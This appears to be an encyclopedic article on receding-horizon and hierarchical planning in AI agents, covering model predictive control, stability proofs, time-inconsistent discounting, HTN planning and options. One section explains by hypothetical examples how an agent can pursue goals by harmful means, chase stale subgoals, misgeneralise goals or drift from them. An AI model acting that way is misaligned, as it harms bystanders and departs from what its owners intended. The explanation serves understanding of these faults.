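# Hierarchical and receding-horizon planning in AI agents and the control of their objectives

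## How a planning agent chooses, acts and replans

A planning agent is a machine or program that chooses actions by predicting their results. Chess programs, delivery robots, refinery controllers and software agents built on language models all fit this description to some degree. Few work everything out in advance. Many plan a limited distance ahead, carry out part of the plan, check the result and plan again, which is called *receding-horizon planning*. Many also divide planning into levels, with a coarse plan setting targets for a finer one, which is called *hierarchical planning*. Both methods affect what the agent ends up pursuing. An agent that looks only a short way ahead can rate a poor action as good, and a lower level can keep working towards a target after the reason for it has gone.

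### The parts and the loop

The *objective* is a goal to reach, a reward to maximise or a cost to minimise. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* separates achievement goals, which must hold at the end, from maintenance goals, which must hold in every state. Its example is a delivery robot that must bring someone coffee (achievement) without making a mess or hurting anyone (maintenance). The *world model* predicts the result of each action. A *search* runs sequences of actions through the model and keeps the one that scores best on the objective. *Execution* sends the chosen actions to motors, valves or a computer's command line. *Observation* then gives the agent the actual state of the world, which may differ from the predicted one.

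World models differ in form. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a planner for a mobile robot. The planner models the world as a collection of logical statements about, for example, which box is in which room. Each action has a list of the conditions it needs and the statements it makes true or false. A refinery controller instead uses equations, which engineers usually fit to test data from the plant.

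The receding-horizon loop puts the parts together. Engineers know it as model predictive control (MPC).

```
s ← observe()
repeat until the task is done or someone stops the agent:
    search for the actions a[0] … a[H−1] that score best on the
        objective, when the world model predicts their effects from s
    carry out a[0] … a[K−1]            (K is at most H)
    s ← observe()
    correct the world model where the observation contradicts it
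```

H is the *planning horizon*, the number of future steps that a plan covers. K is the number of *executed steps*, those that the agent carries out before it plans again. Written as a cost, the search in the third line looks for the actions that minimise

c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) + V(s_H), where s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).

Here f is the world model, c is the cost of one step, and V is a terminal value, an estimate of the cost of everything after the horizon.

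In the standard engineering version, K is 1. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes controllers that compute a sequence of future adjustments, send only the first to the plant and repeat the calculation at the next interval. The lecture notes *Model Predictive Control* give the same rule. Keviczky (2006) says the controller applies "the first part" of the sequence, which leaves K open. H does not have to be a fixed number either. An agent that must reach a place may look ahead for as many steps as the trip turns out to need, and a module that keeps a legged robot upright has no last step.

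### Planning once, and not planning at all

If H covers the whole task and K equals H, the agent plans once, executes the whole plan and never revises it. Gat (1998) reports in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that most AI researchers before about 1985 built mobile robots roughly this way, and put nearly all their effort into the planning and the world model. Gat describes two problems with this approach. Planning takes time, so the world may change before the plan is ready. And when a step has an unexpected outcome, the robot carries out the remaining steps in a situation they weren't meant for. Roboticists called the result "running researcher syndrome" because someone had to chase the robot and hit the emergency stop.

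At the other extreme, the agent makes no predictions and only reacts. *Teleo-Reactive Programs* describes a program as an ordered list of rules, each pairing a condition with an action. The agent scans the list from the top and takes the action of the first rule whose condition is true. Such a robot has no plan that could go out of date. Rodney Brooks's reactive robots of the mid-1980s moved around the laboratory quickly while plan-based machines were still computing. But a robot that stores nothing depends wholly on what its sensors report at that moment. Gat mentions ultrasonic sensors whose pulses glance off a smooth surface, so that the robot drives into a wall it could have avoided with even a brief memory. Herbert, the most ambitious robot of this family, was built to fetch soda cans in an office, but Gat knew of no record of it ever completing the task without a fault.

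An agent with K = 1 may still look fifty steps ahead each time and discard forty-nine of them, so it is not reactive in this sense. A small K limits how long the agent can act on a stale prediction, which is at most K steps if the next observation reveals the mistake.

### A delivery robot meets a blocked corridor

Suppose a robot has to carry coffee from a kitchen to an office. The north corridor runs straight between the two rooms and is 8 metres long. A second corridor runs parallel to it, 3 metres to the south, so the route through it is 3 + 8 + 3 = 14 metres. At each step the robot either moves one metre in one of four directions or waits. Each step incurs a penalty of 1 until the coffee arrives. Let H be 20 and K be 4.

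The first search finds a plan of eight moves east. The robot makes four of them, then observes that a stack of crates, which is not on its map, fills the corridor at the five-metre mark. It adds the crates to its world model and searches again from where it stands. The best plan now is to go back four metres and take the southern route, 18 moves in all, which still fits within the horizon. The whole trip takes 22 moves, while a robot with a correct map would have needed 14.

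If the robot executed K = 8 moves before replanning, it would run into the crates on its fifth move and spend the other three pushing against them. With a planning horizon of H = 10, no plan starting at the crates reaches the office, so the robot has to judge plans by something other than arrival. If it uses the straight-line distance remaining at the end of the plan, a crude terminal value, waiting at the crates leaves 4 metres and ten moves of the detour leave nearly 6. The robot therefore waits, and it waits again at the next search. The detour scores better than waiting only when H is at least 13.

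*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes a similar episode that was anticipated, not recorded from a run, for a real robot, a wheeled vehicle at the Stanford Research Institute. The robot has to push three boxes together. Its model puts one box in the wrong place, omits another and shows a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the omitted box, photographs it, adds it to the model and tries the same action again. It then discovers that two of the three boxes are already side by side and skips the step for joining them. The old plan fails altogether at the closed door, and the planner finds a route through two other doors.

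PLANEX, the program behind this, replans only when its current plan no longer applies, rather than every K steps. For each point in the plan, it holds a list of the statements that must be true for the rest of the plan to work. Before each action, it tests these lists from last to first. If the last one holds, the task is done. If an earlier one holds, the robot carries out the action that follows it. If none holds, the planner starts again, and it may aim for any point where the robot could rejoin the old plan. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, point out that this preference for the old plan is a rule of thumb. It assumes that replanning takes a lot of computation, and a new plan from the current state might be shorter. Their monitor also treated sensor readings as correct, so it did not allow for the possibility that the door was open and the reading wrong.

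### Adding a second level

With five options at each step, a horizon of 20 allows about 95 trillion sequences. Planners avoid checking them one by one, but because there are so many, designers look for a coarser description. Suppose an upper level plans over the four places on this floor: the kitchen, the two corridors and the office. Its first plan is kitchen, north corridor, office. Crossing the corridor counts as a single step, called a macro-action, which the upper level passes down as a *subgoal* consisting of the coordinates of the corridor's far end and a time limit. The lower level plans movements of a few centimetres and looks a metre or two ahead. It can steer round a chair without informing the upper level. At the crates it makes no progress, the time runs out and it reports failure. The upper level then marks the north corridor as closed and makes a new plan: kitchen, south corridor,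 office.

*Hierarchical Control*, from the same textbook as *Agent Design Space*, gives code for a robot of this type. The upper layer has a list of named locations and allows 200 steps for each. The middle layer receives only coordinates. It heads for them and turns left whenever a whisker on the robot's front touches something, which is a purely reactive rule within a planned trip. Lower layers run faster and have shorter horizons. When the time limit expires, the upper layer goes on to the next location as if the robot had arrived. It only follows a plan it has been given, and a report of failure does not change what it does. Gat advised that low-level routines should at least always detect their own failures so that a higher level can respond, though that response has to be designed separately.

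Because the work is divided between levels, the upper level's model does not include chairs and the lower level's objective does not include coffee.

### Where the ideas came from

The moving horizon came from industrial process control. Qin and Badgwell trace the idea to a 1963 paper by Propoi but credit industry with putting it to work. Skogestad (2025), in *Original work on DMC by Charlie Cutler*, dates the main step, solving the problem repeatedly on a computer while the plant runs, to Cutler's 1969 doctoral proposal. Engineers at Shell had a first application in 1973. Jacques Richalet developed a similar software package in France that year, and Skogestad thinks it unlikely that he or Cutler knew of the other's work before 1979. The motive was economic, since a plant often earns most when it runs at its limits, and a controller that predicts violations can stay closer to those limits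 without crossing them. Refineries also already had a hierarchy of control. In the scheme that Qin and Badgwell draw, one program sets economic targets for the whole plant every day, another refines them for each unit every hour, the predictive controller acts every minute and simple feedback loops act every second. Symbolic planning came out of AI research at the Stanford Research Institute on a robot named Shakey, a cart with a trembling camera. Most earlier AI work on problem solving had dealt with chess, puzzles and proofs, in which a move always does what the rules prescribe. Shakey's actions could go wrong, so its builders had to work out what it should do when they did. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) then had the system save solved plans in a general form and reuse them as "macro actions".

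### Four meanings of "its own objectives"

An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps to reach another goal. The same behaviour can serve either kind. *Agent Design Space* gives the example of the order "deliver coffee to Chris and make sure you always have power", which assigns power as a final goal. Without the second half of the order, a robot with a long enough horizon will still drive to the charger when its battery runs low, but only so that it can deliver the coffee. Once the last order is complete, only the first robot still has a reason to charge.

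People who worry that an agent will act on its own objectives may mean any of four things, only some of which involve a change in its final goal.

A planning agent may pursue its assigned goal by harmful means. If the owner asks for coffee in the office as fast as possible and the crates in the way are light, the robot's fastest plan is to ram them aside along with the person stacking them. The robot still has the owner's final goal, but its objective lacks the maintenance goal of not hurting anyone, so the search gives no weight to that harm. The same fault can have milder effects. The same textbook describes a tutoring program that maximises the probability that a student knows a concept, and so keeps teaching and testing it whenever there is the slightest doubt.

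An agent can also keep pursuing a subgoal that no longer serves a purpose. Suppose the person who ordered the coffee meets the robot in the south corridor and takes the cup. Unless the upper level withdraws the subgoal, the lower level still drives to the coordinates it was given, and the robot arrives at the office with an empty tray. PLANEX guards against this by checking before every action whether the task is already complete, but the list-following controller in *Hierarchical Control* has no such test.

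Training can instill a wrong goal from the start. Suppose the robot learned its job by trial and reward in a building where whoever ordered coffee always left the door open. Going to the person who ordered and going to the open door would have earned the same reward on every trip, so the training record could not be used to distinguish the two goals. In a new building, the robot steers skilfully to an open door and offers coffee to someone who didn't order it. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the robot's skill carries over to the new setting but the intended goal does not.

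*Goal drift* happens during a run. Suppose the robot keeps its instructions in a written note, which it shortens and rewrites after each trip to save memory. In the morning, the instruction is to bring coffee to whoever ordered it. The robot then spends some hours dealing with crates, and the rewritten note has more about the corridor and less about the coffee. By four o'clock the robot is clearing the corridor while orders wait. Comparing each subgoal with the stored objective would have stopped the trip with the empty tray, but it doesn't help here because the stored objective itself has changed.

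Different faults in a planning agent can be hard to tell apart from outside. A robot that stands with a cold coffee at the door of an empty room may have a stale subgoal, a wrongly learned goal or a corrupted note, and each needs a different repair. Mathematical results show what must happen when their assumptions hold, and theoretical arguments give reasons to expect a behaviour that nobody has proved will occur. Experiments on planners show the effects of changing H, K or the rule for replanning. Controlled tests show what an agent does in constructed situations, and inspecting a neural network can show whether it holds a plan or goal that affects its actions. Observing agents on real systems shows what they do in use, but usually without the comparison needed to determine why.

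## Mathematical results on planning over a moving horizon

An agent that replans at every step carries out only the first step of each plan. Even if each plan is the best available when the agent makes it, the steps together may not form a sensible course of action, or the agent may reach a state from which no acceptable plan exists. Control engineers have proved that certain conditions rule out both failures. Decision theorists have shown that without such conditions, even a planner with a perfect model can postpone its goal forever.

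### The problem the controller solves

Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, starts from the same sum of costs as the loop in the previous section and adds limits and a destination:

```
choose a[0] … a[H−1] to minimise
    c(s[0],a[0]) + … + c(s[H−1],a[H−1]) + V(s[H])
subject to
    s[t+1] = f(s[t],a[t])        the world model
    a[t] in A  and  s[t] in S    limits on actions and states
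    s[H] in T                    the terminal set
```

The stage cost c is zero at a target state, such as a reactor's intended temperature, and grows with distance from it. V is the terminal cost. A and S are the sets of permitted actions and states. For example, a valve has a maximum opening, and the pressure must stay under a limit. Every plan must end in the terminal set T, a region around the target. A plan that meets all these requirements is *feasible*.

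The controller executes the first action and solves the problem again from the new state. The setup so far does not guarantee that the new problem has a feasible plan, a property engineers call recursive feasibility. It also does not guarantee stability, which requires that the system reach the target and that a system starting near the target stay near it.

### Why a feasible plan stays available and the cost falls

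The proof needs T and V to fit together. From every state s in T there must be a permitted action b that keeps the system inside T and satisfies

c(s, b) + V(f(s, b)) ≤ V(s).

In words, the terminal cost at s must be at least the cost of one more step plus the terminal cost at the state where that step leads. The simplest choice is to let T contain only the target, with V = 0, and let b be any action that holds the system there. Grüne thinks the survey *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne et al., 2000) was probably the first to develop these conditions systematically.

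Let J(s) be the cost of the best plan from s. Suppose the best plan from s₀ is a₀, …, a_{H−1}, which leads through s₁, s₂ and so on to a state s_H in T. The controller executes a₀, which takes the system to s₁ if the model is right. Deleting a₀ from the old plan and appending the safe action b gives another plan of H steps.

This patched plan is feasible because the steps left over from the old plan still meet the limits and the added step stays inside T. So a feasible plan exists at s₁, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

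The patched plan is also cheaper. It no longer includes c(s₀, a₀). At the far end it replaces V(s_H) with c(s_H, b) + V(f(s_H, b)), which is no larger, by the condition above. The new search looks for the best plan from s₁, and the best plan costs no more than the patched one. Therefore

J(s₁) ≤ J(s₀) − c(s₀, a₀).

J starts finite, never goes below zero, and falls by at least the stage cost at each step. The stage costs over the whole future therefore add up to at most J(s₀), so they must shrink towards zero. Since c is zero only at the target, the system approaches the target. The full stability proof also requires J to be small near the target, so that a small disturbance there can't send the system far away.

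The same argument covers a controller that executes K steps before replanning, if the patched plan drops those K actions and appends K safe ones. It also requires only that the search find a plan at least as good as the patched plan, not the best one, so a program with little computing time can start from the patched plan and keep any improvement it finds.

J(s₀) may be well above the lowest cost that any controller could achieve, because the guarantee requires each plan to reach T within H steps even where a slower approach would have a lower cost. Grüne reports that this gap closes as H grows.

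"Nominal" in Grüne's title refers to the main assumption, that the difference between model and plant is small enough to ignore. If the system is not in s₁ after the first action, the patched plan starts from the wrong place and may break a limit. For linear systems, Baldivieso Monasterios and Trodden describe the loss of both guarantees as the main difficulty when the model includes a persistent disturbance acting on the system. They restore the guarantees by modifying the terminal conditions, provided that the disturbance changes only by a limited amount from one step to the next. The proof also takes the cost function as given, so a controller with the wrong target temperature converges on that temperature just as reliably as it would on the right one.

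### A vehicle that cannot stop in time

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall. At each step it moves forward by its current speed and then can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it the same. From speed 3 it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units to stop. A controller with a horizon of one step (H = 1) and no terminal set checks only the next move, which covers 3 units.

Suppose the vehicle is 7 units from the wall at speed 2, with an objective that favours speed. It moves 2 units and speeds up to 3. The wall is now 5 units away and the vehicle needs 6 to stop, so it can no longer avoid a collision. The one-step check doesn't detect this, because under full braking the vehicle moves 3 units and then 2 more, and neither move breaks a limit. The search fails to find a permitted action only when the vehicle is touching the wall at speed 1, three searches after the one that chose to speed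 up.

A controller with H = 4 would have rejected the speed-up, because every plan that begins with it hits the wall by the fourth move. With a suitable terminal set, a controller with H = 1 would reject it too. Let T be the set of states in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance, which is v(v + 1)/2 at speed v. Speeding up and holding speed 2 both leave 5 units to the wall, but the stopping distance is 6 after speeding up, which puts the state outside T, and 3 after holding speed, which keeps it inside. Braking is the safe final action because it leads from any state in T to another state in T.

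The designer has to work out the stopping distance in advance, which is easy for a vehicle on a straight line. A designer who leaves out the terminal set can instead check that every permitted state has a permitted action leading to another permitted state. The state "touching the wall at speed 1" fails this check. Grüne calls the check very difficult for general systems, and constructing a set that passes it even harder.

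Many controllers have no terminal set and no terminal cost and depend on a long horizon. Grüne gives a condition under which this works. Suppose that, for every horizon up to H, the cost of the best plan from any state is at most g times the cost of the cheapest single step from that state. Then J falls at each step by at least a fraction α of the stage cost. For a constant g,

α = 1 − (g − 1)^H / (g^{H−1} − (g − 1)^{H−1}).

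If α is positive, the system converges on the target and the total cost is at most 1/α times the lowest possible. With g = 2, a horizon of 2 gives α = 0, so there is no guarantee. A horizon of 3 gives α = 2/3, so the total cost is at most 1.5 times the optimum, and a horizon of 5 keeps it within about 7 per cent of the optimum. With g = 4, the shortest horizon with a guarantee is 6, and the bound there is about 15 times the optimum. Designers can often shorten the necessary horizon by choosing a stage cost that immediately penalises states far from the target, so that leaving such a state lowers the total cost of even a short plan.

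### An agent that always waits

The argument from falling costs no longer applies if delay adds no cost. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example with the worst possible result. At every step, an agent can either wait or stop and collect a one-time reward. The reward is 1/2 if it stops at once, 2/3 after one wait, 3/4 after two, and so on towards 1.

Suppose the agent has H = 2 and K = 1 and values a reward now and a reward at the next step equally. On the first step it compares 1/2 for stopping with 2/3 for waiting once and then stopping, so it waits. On the second step it could stop for 2/3, but its horizon now includes the 3/4, so it waits again. It continues this way forever and collects nothing, even though its model is perfect and each plan is the best within its horizon.

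A longer horizon does not help, because an agent with H = 100 plans to stop on the hundredth step and each replanning moves that step one later. The agent can stop if it replans less often. With H = 2 and K = 2, it waits once, stops as planned and collects 2/3.

This is *time inconsistency*, in which the agent changes its plan only because time has passed. The coffee robot at the crates also changed its plan, but it had learned something new. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather have $100 that day than $110 the next.

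Now let the agent look at the whole future but multiply a reward by 0.9 for every step of delay, which is *geometric discounting*.

| Waits before stopping | Reward | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.6075 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.583 |

The agent plans to wait twice. After the first wait it replans, and the remaining options are worth 0.667, 0.675 and 0.648. These are the old values divided by 0.9, so their order is the same and the agent waits once more. After the second wait, stopping is worth 0.75 and waiting again is worth 0.72, so the agent stops.

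### Which ways of weighing the future keep a plan stable

Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which agents behave like this. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent, when it plans at time k, gives to a reward at time t. Its plans stay the same in every possible environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number q_k such that

d(k, t) = q_k · d(1, t) for all t from k onwards.

For plans to stay consistent, all the weights that still matter must grow or shrink by the same factor. This is sufficient because multiplying the value of every plan by one positive number doesn't change which plan is best. It is also necessary. For a reward at time t₁ and another at time t₂, the amounts can be chosen so that the agent is exactly indifferent between them at the start. If its plans are consistent, it must still be indifferent at time k, so the ratio of the two weights has not changed. Since this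 holds for every pair of times, all the weights must have changed by the same factor.

A 1955 result by the economist Robert Strotz is a special case of this theorem. Suppose the weight depends only on the delay, so that d(k, t) = w(t − k). Applied to times 1 and 2, the theorem requires w(n) = q₂ · w(n + 1) for every delay n. Each weight is then a fixed fraction of the one before, which is geometric discounting. Every other rule based on delay alone is inconsistent in some environment. Two examples are hyperbolic discounting, w(n) = 1/(1 + κn), which economists often use to describe people, and the plain moving horizon, whose weights are 1 for H steps and 0 afterwards. In the waiting example, the reward at the third step has weight 0 when the agent plans at the first step and weight 1 when it plans at the second.

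An agent can avoid the problem without discounting if its plan ends on a fixed date. The horizon then shortens as the date approaches, and each reward before it keeps a weight of 1. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give their agents a fixed lifetime for this reason.

The theorem classes a rule as inconsistent if it fails in even one possible environment, so it does not show how often inconsistency occurs. Programs for chess and similar games have long searched to a fixed depth, which is a moving horizon of the kind that fails in the waiting example. Lattimore and Hutter remark that serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, presumably because most strategic games do not have rewards arranged as in that example, but they cite no measurements.

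They prove that slight inconsistency does only slight harm. They measure harm by regret, the value that the agent loses, judged by its initial weights, because its later selves depart from the original plan. Apart from an arbitrarily small remainder, regret can't exceed the accumulated differences between the weights that the agent uses at different times. Rounding errors in a geometric discount therefore do little harm. Cutting off a consistent discount at a large enough depth also does little harm, because the weights beyond the cut were already small. In the waiting example, even a shallow cut is enough. With a discount of 0.9 and H = 2, the agent compares 0.5 for stopping with 0.6 for waiting, then 0.667 with 0.675, then 0.75 with 0.72, and stops after two waits, like the agent that looks at the whole future. For the undiscounted agent, the weight at the edge of the horizon drops from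 1 to 0, so the bound doesn't guarantee that regret is small.

Finance has a similar problem, because banks and regulators often judge risk over a window that moves forward with time. Cohen and Elliott (2018), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, show that investment decisions based on such a window are not time-consistent in general. They propose a weaker standard called dependability. A plan is dependable if an investor who could have considered the later changes at the start would have rated the revised plan at least as highly as the original. Moving-horizon investment meets this standard under certain assumptions about the available policies. The agent that waits forever fails it, because its original plan was worth 2/3 and its actual behaviour is worth nothing.

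### Planning around one's own inconsistency

An agent that knows it will change its mind could take this into account. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each time step as a separate player in a game, and look for a policy that no player would want to deviate from when its turn comes. They prove that at least one such policy always exists under their assumptions. The waiting agent with H = 2 has exactly two such policies. One is to stop at every odd step, so the agent stops immediately and collects 1/2. The other is to stop at every even step. The agent at step 1 then waits because it expects its successor to stop. The agent at step 2 expects its successor to wait, which would leave it with no reward within its horizon, so it stops and collects 2/3.

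The first player can choose between the two here, but in general different policies of this kind have different values, and nothing determines which one the players will follow. The agent must also know exactly how it will weigh the future at every later time. Lattimore and Hutter see the difficulty as another reason to use consistent discounting from the outset. Cohen and Elliott also point out that, with a moving horizon, the planner can predict tomorrow's decision only by looking as far as tomorrow's horizon, which is one day beyond today's. Predicting the next day's decision adds another day, and so on, so the planner soon has to consider the distant future that the horizon was meant to exclude.

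### Procrastination in a simulator

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues tested these predictions in AIXIjs, a browser-based simulator. Their agent could take a reward of 4 at any step, or give it up for six consecutive steps and receive 1,000 on the sixth. The agent had a correct model of this world, so learning could not cause any inconsistency. It planned ten steps ahead by sampling 10,000 action sequences, and each run lasted 200 steps. They counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

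The paper reports no inconsistent actions with geometric discounting at any setting. At a discount factor of 0.4 or lower, the agent always took the small reward and ended with 792. At 0.6 or higher, it always took the large one and ended with 33,000. At 0.5 it switched between the two, which the paper attributes to inaccuracy in the search, since the two options were worth nearly the same.

With hyperbolic discounting, Lamont and colleagues varied κ from 1 to 3. At κ = 1.8, all 200 actions were inconsistent, and they describe the agent as "eternally procrastinating". At every step, it planned to take the small reward once and then spend six steps on the large one, but after taking the small reward it made the same plan again.

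The simulation shows that a working planner can get into this loop, but the particular value of κ is somewhat doubtful. In the formula, a larger κ makes an agent more short-sighted, whereas the simulated agent was short-sighted up to κ = 1.8 and far-sighted above it. At κ = 1.8, the formula also gives the large reward a value of 100 if the agent sets out at once and about 85 if it sets out one step later, so waiting would lose about 15 to gain 4. The program may have used a different function from the one printed in the paper.

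### The choice of horizon

An agent that plans over an infinite horizon instead of a moving one can still delay endlessly. Hutter (2003) finds this in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* for AIXI, his mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which no computer could run exactly.

His example is an agent that earns l days of holiday by working for √l days in a row. Each day of holiday brings a reward of 1, and work brings none. If the agent will exist for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would bring a total reward of only about 73. The longer the agent's lifetime, the longer it should work before its first holiday. If its lifetime is infinite, working a little longer before the holiday is always better, so the agent never starts the holiday and its total reward is zero.

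Hutter considers several ways to choose the horizon and finds drawbacks in most of them. A fixed lifetime gives the right answer if the designer knows it, but people often decide how long to run an agent based on the quality of its results. Geometric discounting with discount factor γ imposes a time scale of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and nothing in the problem determines γ. Maximising the average reward over an infinite future doesn't penalise wasted time, because any finite number of bad steps leaves the average unchanged. The horizon could also grow with the agent's age, much as people of age k seldom plan more than k years ahead. Hutter thinks this might meet all practical needs but is uneasy about building in such a limit from the start. He favours a discount that gives a reward at step k the weight 2^−L, where L is the length of the shortest program that computes k. The resulting horizon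 grows faster than any computable function, and a designer who wants a more short-sighted agent can still get one by shrinking the later rewards. Hutter does not know whether the choice of horizon hardly matters, as long as the horizon is very large, or will prove to be a central problem for planning in any AI system.

Lamont and colleagues also simulated an agent whose horizon grows with age, by giving a reward at time t the weight t^−1.01. This rule passes the consistency test because the weight of a given date never changes, and they recorded no inconsistent actions. But the agent's behaviour changed greatly over the run. It took only the small reward for about 100 steps, then began to mix the two, and pursued only the large one towards the end. Someone who had watched the first half of the run would have predicted the second half wrongly, even though the agent's preferences stayed fixed.

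### Terminal values and their errors

A terminal value offers another way out, because it can stand in for the part of the future that the search doesn't reach. Let V*(s) be the largest total of discounted rewards obtainable from state s, and let r be the reward for one step. *Bellman's equation* states that

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ V*(f(s, a)) ].

The best total from here is the best combination of one reward and the best total from the next state. Replace V* on the right-hand side with its own definition, and repeat this until H rewards appear:

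V*(s) = max over a₀, …, a_{H−1} of [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^{H−1}r_{H−1} + γ^H V*(s_H) ].

The expression in brackets is the score that a receding-horizon planner gives an H-step plan when it uses V* as the terminal value. The planner's first action is therefore optimal for the whole future, even when H is 1. Cohen and Elliott prove that decisions based on Bellman's equation are also time-consistent, for any set of available policies.

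In the waiting example with a discount of 0.9, the exact values after one, two and three waits are 0.675, 0.75 and 0.8. An agent with H = 1 first compares 0.5 for stopping with 0.9 × 0.675 = 0.6075 for waiting. After one wait it compares 0.667 with 0.675, and after two waits it compares 0.75 with 0.72. It therefore waits twice and then stops, although it searches only one step ahead.

Real agents have only an estimate of V*. If the estimate is wrong by at most ε in any state, discounting reduces the error in a plan's score to at most γ^H ε. In the worst case, the planner overrates a poor plan by that amount and underrates the best plan by the same amount, so a single choice can lose up to 2γ^H ε. If the agent replans at every step, its total future loss is at most 2γ^H ε / (1 − γ).

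The effect on behaviour can be much more abrupt than this formula suggests. Suppose the agent in the waiting example has H = 1 and a terminal value that is too high by the same amount in every state where it is still waiting.

| Error in the terminal value | Waits before stopping | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.6075 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.583 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 0.214 |
| 0.12 | never stops | 0 |

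An error of 0.12 is enough to cause endless waiting again, this time in an agent with a consistent discount. Searching further ahead reduces this effect. With the same error, the agent stops after three waits when H = 2 and after the correct two when H = 3.

Many modern agents learn their terminal values from experience, which can bring long-term incentives back into an agent that searches only a few steps ahead. Learned planners also make scoring errors. A longer search gives less weight to errors in the terminal value but relies on the world model for more steps, and the bound above holds only if that model is exact.

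## Mathematical results on dividing a plan into levels

A planner that searches further ahead depends less on its terminal value, but every extra step multiplies the number of action sequences to search. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are 1,000,000 sequences of six steps. If the planner knows a state that a good plan passes through halfway, it can search separately for three steps that reach this state and three that lead from there to the goal. Each search covers 1,000 sequences, so the total falls to 2,000.

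A search for an n-step plan with b actions per step covers b^n sequences. With a correct subgoal every m steps, it covers (n/m) · b^m, which grows in proportion to n. For a 60-step plan with 10 actions per step, a subgoal every three steps reduces the search from 10^60 sequences to 20,000. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* gives a general proof that levels can reduce search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution, and lists assumptions sufficient to guarantee this.

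The formula leaves out the computation needed to find the subgoals. An upper level that has to arrange 20 subgoals must itself do a long search, so longer problems need more levels. The formula also holds only if the lower level can reach each subgoal and continue from it.

### Coarse plans that have no detailed version

*Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) describes ABSTRIPS, a modified version of STRIPS that builds its own levels by leaving out detail. It ranks each action's preconditions by importance and first plans as though the less important ones always held. It then restores them one level at a time and adds the steps needed to meet them. Sacerdoti reported large gains in problem-solving power.

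Suppose the coffee robot has one arm, and the north corridor has a door that swings shut by itself. The upper level ignores doors and arms, so it picks the north corridor because it is shorter. At the door, the lower level has to meet two conditions at once, holding the cup and having a free hand for the handle. If the robot puts the cup down to open the door, the door shuts before it can pick the cup up again. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* traces such failures to an unstated assumption that the conditions left out as details are independent. When they are not, ABSTRIPS can make the planner perform worse.

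Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, defined a property that lets a hierarchy avoid this. A hierarchy has the property if, whenever some detailed plan solves the problem, the planner can turn every coarse plan into a detailed one without going back to the upper level. The one-armed robot's hierarchy lacks it, because the southern route works but the coarse plan through the north corridor has no detailed version. They also gave conditions that guarantee the property and that a program can check quickly. The conditions are not necessary, so a hierarchy that fails the check may still have the property.

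*Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, by the same two researchers, describes the property as a strong requirement that practical hierarchies often don't meet. It models the amount of search needed when a coarse plan has only some probability p of working out in detail. A much simpler calculation illustrates the effect. In the six-step example, each attempt searches about 2,000 sequences, and if attempts succeed independently, the planner needs 1/p attempts on average. It therefore searches about 4,000 sequences on average when p = 1/2 and about 1,000,000 when p = 1/500, as many as it would without levels.

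An agent that finds a dead end while it is still planning loses only computing time. A robot that plans its whole route before leaving the kitchen finds the dead end then, but one that plans only the next few metres doesn't find it until it reaches the door.

### Hierarchical task networks

In a *hierarchical task network* (HTN), the designer supplies tasks and ways of breaking them down.

```
deliver coffee    →  fill cup; cross to office; hand over cup
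cross to office   →  follow north corridor
cross to office   →  go to south corridor; follow it; go to office
```

Each line is a *method*. The planner replaces each compound task using one of that task's methods until only basic actions remain, and it looks for an order in which the robot can carry them out. If the north corridor fails, it tries the other method for crossing to the office. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (Geier and Bercher, 2011) defines a task network as a finite set of tasks with a partial order, so some pairs of tasks have a fixed order and others may run in either order or interleave.

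STRIPS accepts any sequence of actions that brings about the goal, whereas an HTN planner accepts only sequences that its methods can generate. For example, if a colleague is walking to the office anyway, a STRIPS planner with a suitable action could have the robot hand her the cup. The network above does not allow this. Designers can use a task network to keep an agent to approved procedures, but the agent cannot use good plans that the methods don't generate.

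Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) proved in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* that plan existence is undecidable when the task network is unrestricted. No program can correctly determine, for every network and starting state, whether a plan exists.

The difficulty comes from combining recursion with interleaving. A method can include the task that it breaks down, as in "sort boxes → pick up a box; sort boxes; put down a box". With a second method that ends the recursion, this task can produce infinitely many sequences of actions. Recursive tasks can generate any context-free language, the kind used to describe the syntax of programs. When two such tasks are interleaved, conditions on their actions can force each step of one to match a step of the other. A plan then exists exactly when the two languages have a sequence in common, and no algorithm can decide that for every pair of context-free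 languages.

A systematic search will eventually find a plan if one exists. If none exists, the search may run forever, so a lower level that reports failure only after exhausting its search may never report it. Designers can make it decidable whether a plan exists by having every method put its tasks in a fixed order, although the time needed can still grow exponentially or faster. Geier and Bercher prove that the question is also decidable if the planner may insert tasks that no method calls for, but this gives the designer less control over procedure.

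### Options and their values

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave macro-actions a precise form in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries to maximise a total of rewards. An *option* has three parts:

- the set of states in which the agent may start it
- a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state
- a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state

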